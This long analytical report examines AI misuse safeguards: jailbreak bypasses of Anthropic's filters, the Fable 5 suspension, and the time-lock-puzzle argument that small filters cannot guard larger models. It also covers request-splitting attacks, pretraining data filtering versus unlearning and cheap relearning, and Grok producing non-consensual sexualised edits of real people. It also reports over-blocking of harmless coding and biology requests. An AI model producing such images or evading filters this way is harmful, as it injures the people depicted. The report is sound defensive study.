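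There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to bypass. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious hole, after 30 hours of work. But if it were exactly as leaky as its predecessor, testers would still have found at most one hole in that many queries about 48% of the time. The table also leaves out a weakness in the predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal bypasses for that earlier system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

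An attacker who gets past the filters may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions while using two bypass methods. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### How long it takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal bypasses in every system it had tested. But the working time its experts needed to find them had risen steeply for some models. For biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase.

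That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models and one subject that developers had worked hard to protect, so it does not show a trend for all AI products. The institute's seven hours also cannot be compared directly with the 27 hours that Anthropic's paid testers needed on average to find a universal bypass in the older design. The testers, the questions and the definition of success differed, and the 27-hour average includes only testers who succeeded.

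Working time also measures only how long the first discovery takes. Once somebody shares the method, the next person may need only minutes. A filter that takes experts seven hours to bypass protects the public for long only if the developer notices the bypass and blocks it before it spreads.

A failed search for a bypass can also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's outside test in the previous section found no universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has no obvious reason to play down its result. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and a limited budget, and the researchers who found the bypass tried something different.

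### Can a weaker filter guard a stronger model?

A filter that examines every request has to be cheap to run, so developers usually make it smaller than the model it protects. In Anthropic's final 2026 system, the second filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters were consistently harder to bypass, but a larger filter also makes every conversation more expensive.

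Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to argue that this difference in computing power leaves a gap no training can close. Their argument relies on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can recover it by doing a set amount of computation, but nobody can recover it with much less. Suppose the model can afford that computation and the filter can't:

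1. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle.
2. The filter cannot open the puzzle in the time it has, and cannot tell it from a puzzle that hides a cake recipe.
3. The filter must therefore block both or let both through.
4. If it lets them through, the model can open the harmful one and answer it.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, attackers can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from ordinary ones, so blocking everything that looks like a puzzle doesn't solve the problem. A second result describes a setting in which filtering the output is also computationally infeasible.

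Both results depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, but cryptographers believe they do because nobody has found a shortcut through certain long chains of calculation. People trust the encryption on a bank's website for much the same reason. The theorem also shows only that such models are possible. A commercial model might fail to solve the puzzle, or it might solve it, recognise the request as harmful and refuse.

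Ball and colleagues recommend something close to that last possibility. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot provide safety by themselves, and that the system capable of understanding a request must be the one that judges it. Anthropic's probe falls between an outside filter and a model that judges requests itself. It is a tiny classifier, but it reads the guarded model's internal activity, so it can use computation the model has already done. The argument about outside filters does not obviously apply to it, although an attacker may still find inputs that mislead it.

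### Harmful tasks in innocent pieces

Filters judge one request or one conversation at a time, so a person can get around them without cryptography by dividing a harmful task into questions that are each innocent. Some of Anthropic's testers tried this in 2025. A stricter filter helps little, because each answer may be harmless on its own.

Goertzel therefore argues that developers should make claims about whole campaigns of requests. He notes that if a filter lets through one attempt in a thousand, someone who makes a few thousand roughly independent attempts will almost certainly get through. Monitoring helps a great deal because each failed attempt sets off an alarm, so the developer can close the account long before one succeeds.

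Someone who splits a task into harmless questions may not set off any alarms. To catch that person, the developer has to keep conversations and look for a pattern across them. Anthropic required customers' Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days, partly for this kind of research, and admitted that the policy lost it goodwill. It relaxed the policy for the next version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that will keep the data in storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. Even with retention, a single developer's log won't contain the whole pattern if the pieces of a task are spread over several accounts or several companies' products.

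Whether a piece of a task is harmful sometimes depends on what the person does next. For example, repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding a flaw. In June 2026, the US government forced one of the world's most capable models offline because of this ambiguity.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its filters had to keep users from accessing the model's hacking abilities.

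Researchers at Amazon soon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reported on 18 June that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also mentioned the finding to White House officials a week earlier, on a call arranged for another purpose.

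The next day, 12 June, the government used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

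Each side blamed the other. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

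Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. After further tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also said that thousands of hours of testing had revealed no universal bypass for Fable 5.

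Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that the prompts were designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The Wall Street Journal gave a more alarming description, saying that Amazon had obtained information that could aid cyberattacks and "was supposed to be off-limits", as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because defenders and attackers can use the same list of flaws.

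Anthropic's design made such a dispute more likely. The company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is sensible protection, but it also means that people can technically bypass the filter and get something harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within this margin.

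On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint work.

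The new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often, as Anthropic had warned. Within days, users complained that the model restricted coding tasks more and would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

### Is perfect resistance a reasonable standard?

Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new model. The evidence supports this, since the UK institute has found universal bypasses in every system it reported on, and narrow ones are easier to find. A rule that models must have no bypasses would amount to a ban on powerful public models. Some people want such a ban, but they should argue for it openly.

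According to Sacks, the government wanted one known bypass fixed, so it may not have asked for perfection. It eventually accepted a filter that nearly always stops that technique, but how well the filter stops others is unknown. Anthropic could have agreed to such a fix on the first day while still disputing how serious the bypass was, although it says it had received only verbal evidence of the problem by then.

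A workable standard would measure how much a bypass helps an attacker. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have proposed scoring bypasses by how much they add to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion.

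The proposal has two problems. First, comparing a bypass with existing tools makes sense for a single case, but the tools keep improving. If every developer points to its rivals' latest models, the permitted level of danger rises with each release. Second, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who welcome the shared framework, point out that developers currently grade reports about their own products, usually by unpublished rules, and have reason to play down the results. They want an independent body to do the grading.

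The acceptable failure rate should also depend on whether anyone can repair the damage. Goertzel points out that defenders can detect a break-in and patch the software, but nobody can patch a pathogen after its release. A leak rate that is tolerable for minor software flaws could be far too high for biological weapons, so a single standard for all bypasses would not suit both.

Anthropic has since relaxed its restrictions. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, can be used to find software vulnerabilities, but still not to write exploits for them. The company says its new cybersecurity filters raise 60% fewer false alarms, partly because of this change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to do most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June by bypassing its filters.

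## Can a harmful capability be removed, or kept out from the start?

Leaving the relevant documents out of a model's training data can do a lot to keep it from learning a well-defined body of dangerous knowledge, and works better than trying to erase the knowledge afterwards. But someone who has the weights and the missing documents can put the knowledge back for less than $100 of computing, on current estimates. Leaving documents out also does little against harms that come from combining ordinary skills, and nothing against harms nobody thought of before training.

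### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning goes further than refusal training by trying to suppress the knowledge behind a harmful answer. Researchers start with a "forget set", such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a "retain set" of ordinary text. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, they adjust the model's weights to make the text in the forget set less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. A stronger method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the model until text from the forget set produces internal activity that points in a random direction, while text from the retain set produces much the same activity as before.

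*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Training a large model just for that comparison would cost too much, so researchers usually rely on test questions. They look for scores close to guessing on the forgotten subject and unchanged scores on everything else. But a model can score that badly and still have the facts in its weights, so careful researchers also train it a little further and measure how quickly the knowledge comes back.

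A capability removed from a finished model usually comes back quickly with retraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia and compared ways of removing biology knowledge. After RMU, a method applied once a model is trained, retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text restored the knowledge to the level of an ordinary model, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Newer methods have not solved the problem. The method in *BLADE* (2026) removed almost all trace of the forgotten material from a model's answers, but a single pass of retraining on that material still weakened the effect.

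The likely reason is that unlearning mostly changes how a model uses its stored knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a model treated with the unlearning method RMU improved steeply almost as soon as they began retraining it. Models trained without the material improved gradually, as expected if they were learning it for the first time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless text containing none of the forgotten passages can bring their content back, much as harmless fine-tuning can undo refusals.

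### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Data filtering removes dangerous documents from the training set before training starts, unlike the filters in the previous section. The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on versions with documents related to biological weapons removed.

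As a harmless stand-in for real weapons instructions, they tested with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related subjects such as the genetics of dangerous viruses.

The screening had two stages. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept the document if it found fewer than two. The list had about 6,000 terms and the collection more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* web summary. About nine in ten documents passed this stage, which needs almost no computing. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. Even with the classifier, screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

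The filtered models did no better than guessing when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity much as RMU does, reduced those scores further. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

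The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 24,453 biology documents. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

The resistance looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable documents could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and argue that finding good documents may be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But once one attacker has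 restored the knowledge, they can publish the altered model for others to download, and those others don't need the documents.

Data filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information that somebody supplied. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model with web search could therefore help with whatever the search finds. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is understanding and combining many papers.

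Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied abstracts, so it complements data filtering. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. They also trained models on false biology to try to make the effect of filtering last longer. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores.

### Developers' tests and the effect of size

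Anthropic has tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this reduced a model's performance on weapons-related questions by 33%. The model's score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly. The researchers left open whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

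The study also shows why a data filter's accuracy is weak evidence about the model trained on the filtered data. One classifier was the best at sorting AI-written examples. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the AI-written examples.

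Rathi and Radford got much larger effects by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and replaced medical words and phrases with a blank marker, keeping the rest of each page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

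In this experiment, word-level filtering made refusal training easier, although a developer might worry that a model with no knowledge of a subject can't recognise the questions it should refuse. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document-level filtering did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

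Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and which developers typically release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. After filtering, the improvement from increasing model size was only 36% of the usual amount on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins. Retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

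Restoring the capability took more retraining in larger models, so the amount needed might become a serious obstacle in models far larger than these. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. No published experiment settles what would happen in a leading commercial model.

### Where early measures do not reach

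Removing harmful examples from training data does not help much if a model can produce the same harm by combining what it learned from harmless ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, examined a proposal to remove images of children from the training data of image models that also learn from adult sexual content. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested whether filtered models could still produce a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the children, which would leave millions of images of children in the largest datasets. The filtered models could still produce the stand-in with high probability within 12 attempts, and further training could defeat even perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods offer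 limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

They also found that the filtered models were worse at harmless tasks, such as drawing a playground. An earlier group removed all images of people from its training data and could not get the resulting model to produce any, but few customers would want an image generator with that limit.

Faked nude images of adults are probably even harder to prevent by filtering training data. An image model has to learn about faces and bodies to make useful pictures of people, and the user supplies the victim's photograph with the request. Leaving the victim out of the training data would make little difference, just as leaving out biology papers did little once O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract.

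Some knowledge serves both defence and attack, so removing it would also harm legitimate uses. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives the example of coding, which is highly valuable for legitimate work but also useful for cyberattacks. A developer could remove collections of attack code, but removing the ability to find flaws in code would ruin the model as a programming tool.

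Data filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic or other harmful text. The filtered models' safeguards were sometimes easier to bypass than those of unfiltered models, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from few documents, while a model needs no such knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

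Finally, developers can filter training data only for harms they think of before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers removed sexual content and some personal data, but left detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Filtering for many more harms might still not be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly judged harmless.

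### The cost to legitimate research

People who develop vaccines need some of the same knowledge as people who want to spread disease, and no data filter cleanly separates what each group needs. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged in that group. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text from the training data made models slightly worse at biology. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in chemistry and biology, but they tested with general exam questions, which can't show whether a model has lost knowledge that matters to a virologist.

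One reply is that only a few specialists need this knowledge, so developers can give them access to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a library that only trusted users can access. This approach uses the model's ability to work with supplied text.

Shilov and colleagues instead store dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. During training, text labelled as dangerous changes only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later switches off. The method tolerated labelling mistakes better than data filtering did, though it slowed general learning by about 6%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies a similar idea, with a core model that works alone or with a topic module attached. A developer could then offer the complete model to vetted researchers and the core to everyone else.

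These replies work for models on a developer's own servers, although someone still has to decide whom to trust, and a student or an independent researcher may not qualify. The replies don't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a filtered model, whether a researcher or an attacker, can train the missing knowledge back in.

### What early and late safeguards can each do

For an open-weight model, data filtering is the most durable safeguard with good evidence behind it. An attacker needs suitable documents and some skill in training models to undo it, whereas free software can strip out refusals in minutes. But filtering only delays a capable attacker, so a developer who believes a model would be catastrophic if the missing knowledge were restored should not rely on filtering to justify releasing the weights.

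When a model runs on the developer's servers, data filtering limits what a bypass can achieve. A person who gets past the refusals and output filters still can't obtain facts the model never learned, unless they supply them or the model can look them up. Safeguards added later are needed for nearly everything else, including misuse of coding skill, edited photographs and harms discovered after launch. They are also easier to correct. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter after release, but adding back documents left out of the training data requires training the model itself further.

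Building safeguards in from the start can therefore reasonably mean filtering the training data when the concern is knowledge about weapons. For an image tool that edits photographs of people, it mostly has to mean building and testing output filters before launch.

Early safeguards could also make it easier to show that a model is safe. If a model still lacks a harmful capability after determined retraining, that is a reason to expect that untested requests for it would fail too. At present, outsiders can rarely check whether a model meets this standard. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

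## What happened when Grok's image tool was patched after release?

The January 2026 patches sharply reduced the share of Grok's public pictures on X that were sexualised. Outside testers could still get such pictures by asking Grok in private. The patches' overall effect is unknown because the companies have not published the figures needed to measure it.

### From launch to patch

People can use Grok in three ways, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings of 11 June 2026. They can chat with it privately inside X (Grok on X), use a separate app or website (standalone Grok), or address the @Grok account in a public thread on X, where anyone who can see the thread can also see the reply and any picture in it. Much of the disagreement about the patches comes from people testing different versions.

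xAI gave the @Grok account the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July it launched Grok Imagine, a new image model that was better at preserving a real person's face in an edited photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The model had been available for five months by then, so the button mainly made it easier to use on strangers' photographs.

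Users then made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women and some children. The Decoder dates the start of this to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. But X and xAI told the Office that they had noticed the problem by 28 December and started a crisis protocol that day. They searched for offending posts and acted against the users responsible. The @Grok account also posted an apology on 28 December for a sexualised picture of two young girls.

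xAI introduced the first technical restrictions on 8 January, when it blocked the @Grok account from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. The companies told the regulator that they extended the block to Grok on X and standalone Grok on 14 January. X announced that day that it had "implemented technological measures" against edits showing real people in revealing clothing, as quoted in Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Part of this announcement was narrower than what the companies told the regulator. DW quotes X as saying that it blocked generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear only where such pictures are illegal, and that statement covered the two versions on X but not the standalone one.

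### How many images?

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million it believes Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Center scaled these counts up to about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children, in a table reproduced by The Decoder. The companies had started their crisis protocol before this period began.

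Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. The estimate for children is less certain because each of the 101 images represents about 231. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

The definition matters more than the sampling. According to a New York Times article that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted among its committee documents, the Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include invented people, and adults who asked for a swimsuit picture of themselves. So the 3 million images are not all non-consensual deepfakes, although people often describe them that way. The New York Times estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images over the same eleven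 days.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, estimated percentages rather than a total. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of about 20,000 images that the @Grok account made between 25 December and 1 January, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), also gives a figure of 2% for people who looked 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model, though not all of them were in minimal attire.

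Confirmed cases are far fewer. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images involving children, including known abuse victims, before the restrictions. These counts are minimums, since most victims probably never saw or reported the pictures. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the total. It had asked xAI for a breakdown of harmful images from standalone Grok, and xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one.

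Blocking new images also did not remove existing ones. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct web address.

### The improvement on X

The best evidence that the patches worked is a second sample of @Grok's images, reported in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The report does not give the sample's size, but chance could not explain such a large fall even in a sample of 100 images.

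The share of sexualised images may have fallen for more than one reason, because it depends on how often people ask for them as well as how often Grok complies. Paying, verified users made 22% of the images before X restricted the feature to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users asked for fewer sexualised images, or if people lost interest or feared a ban, the share would have fallen even without a new filter. AI Forensics concludes only that the fall suggests X had put some safeguards in place, and the figures don't support much more than that.

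In March, X made a more modest claim to the Canadian regulator, that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved or how many images remained. If X was comparing with the peak, when the Center's estimate implies about 270,000 sexualised images a day, about 135,000 a day would remain, but the number could be small if the comparison was with an autumn week that had few violations. xAI gave no figures on how well its measures worked for standalone Grok.

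The halving X reported and the larger fall AI Forensics measured may both be accurate, because AI Forensics looked at clothing in pictures from one account, while X counted violations of its own rules. A count of violations also depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a product can seem worse when detection improves and better when it weakens. Comparing the two results would require X to publish how it defined and detected violations and what starting period it used.

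### Reuters' two rounds of tests

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and requested sexually provocative or humiliating edits. They invented scenarios in which the person in the photograph had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

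In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

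The success rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%, which looks like progress. To check whether chance could explain the fall, suppose that Grok's true rate was the same in both rounds. The best estimate of that rate is then 74 out of 98, or 75.5%, and the size of the fall relative to its expected random variation is

z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √[0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)] ≈ 1.6

Researchers usually want a value of at least 1.96 to call a difference statistically significant. If nothing about Grok had changed, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. The results are also compatible with a real fall of 30 percentage points, so they don't show that the safeguards stayed the same either. Reuters said it could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness.

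Even this calculation assumes that the prompts were independent random draws, but the reporters wrote their own scenarios and sometimes made further requests after Grok had complied, so one success could lead to several more. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often Grok complied with ordinary users. The test does show that people could easily get the edits two weeks after X announced that it was preventing them.

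Grok's failures to comply were also hard to interpret. It did not produce the requested image in 24 cases, but it said the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In the others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. Some of these outcomes could have resulted from safeguards and others from ordinary faults.

Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time, so other companies had evidently managed to block these requests. *Grok’d*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience, notes that large-scale abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana had been far less visible, and takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards can work. This comparison is only suggestive, because abuse is easier to see when a chatbot posts its pictures in public threads, as Grok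 did.

Reuters also noted that the public @Grok account had stopped producing sexualised images at the earlier rate. Its results are consistent with those of AI Forensics. The public account improved, but Grok still made sexualised edits for people who asked elsewhere.

### What later tests found

Standalone Grok looked worse from the start. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations in January, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content the previous summer, so that share is not by itself evidence that the safeguards failed. But the conversations also included deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who may have been minors, which AI Forensics reported to French regulators. On 20 January, six days after the companies said they had extended the block to every version, AI Forensics could still produce sexualised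 images of individuals with Grok.

Five months later, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the person's consent, according to the passage quoted by Social Media Today. xAI then removed the links Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Public links are not a random sample of what people make, and an image still online in June may have been made before the patch. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence about xAI's monitoring than about whether the patch worked, because xAI was still hosting material that journalists could find and it had not removed.

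In July, the security company Mindgard reported that a simple prompt could get Grok to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts without explicitly asking for them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that the same technique had worked on ChatGPT, so the rivals that refused Reuters' plain requests could still fail on less direct ones. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, and supplied a video of the bypass working.

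Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, but Axios does not describe a test of that. The result therefore shows a weakness in Grok's image filters, but not that the January block on edits of real people had failed. Axios' unsuccessful attempts do not refute the result.

The company has kept adding restrictions. In October, Britain's media regulator said xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had barred UK users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in standalone Grok, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

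### Why the Canadian regulator was not satisfied

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that Grok had safeguards before December. xAI described filters on requests and outputs, content moderation, and lists of digital fingerprints for detecting known images of child abuse. Those lists can catch copies of known images, but they don't include pictures Grok has just made. X also had rules against abusive content and ways to report it.

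The companies said that "adversarial users" had got around these safeguards with innocent-looking words. AI Forensics disputes this, saying that simple, straightforward requests were enough. Some users may have disguised their requests, but if plain ones worked on the scale that AI Forensics found, the main failure was that Grok had no effective safeguard for these edits.

The Office traced part of the failure to the companies' privacy impact assessments, which are meant to identify risks to people's personal information before a product causes harm. X had assessed Aurora, the earlier image model, but did not update its assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, arguing that the account was only another way to use existing features. The Office disagreed, because a picture posted in a public thread can do much more damage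 than one in a private chat.

xAI's assessment did mention that people could use its model to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, given its existing safeguards, and did not consider what would happen if a large number of users tried at once. A limit on requests from people who had not logged in was supposed to reduce misuse, but it was little help against crowds of logged-in users. X's reports to European regulators had a similar gap. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of its three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

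The Office concluded that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's personal information without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. It thought strong safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost. It also criticised the delay of more than ten days between the start of the crisis protocol and the first technical restrictions. X, however, had written in its updated assessment that the incident showed its response protocol to be effective.

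The Office based its findings on the companies' written submissions and public sources, and reports no tests of its own. It criticized the lack of evidence for the new safeguards, since the companies had described what the measures "will improve" instead of what they had achieved. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which is reasonable because only they have records of the requests, blocks and failures.

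Dufresne said that a reduction by half "is not enough" and that the number has to fall "to almost zero, if not zero" (quoted by Bryant in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*). Zero is unrealistic for an image tool that edits photographs of people, given the limits of filters. "Almost zero" could be a workable standard, but only if somebody defines which images count and decides how to measure the rate.

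### Who is responsible for the images?

X and xAI argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and that the companies were therefore not responsible for obtaining consent from the people in the pictures. In the companies' view, the user chooses the photograph, writes the request and makes the picture for personal or artistic purposes, while Grok only carries out the instruction.

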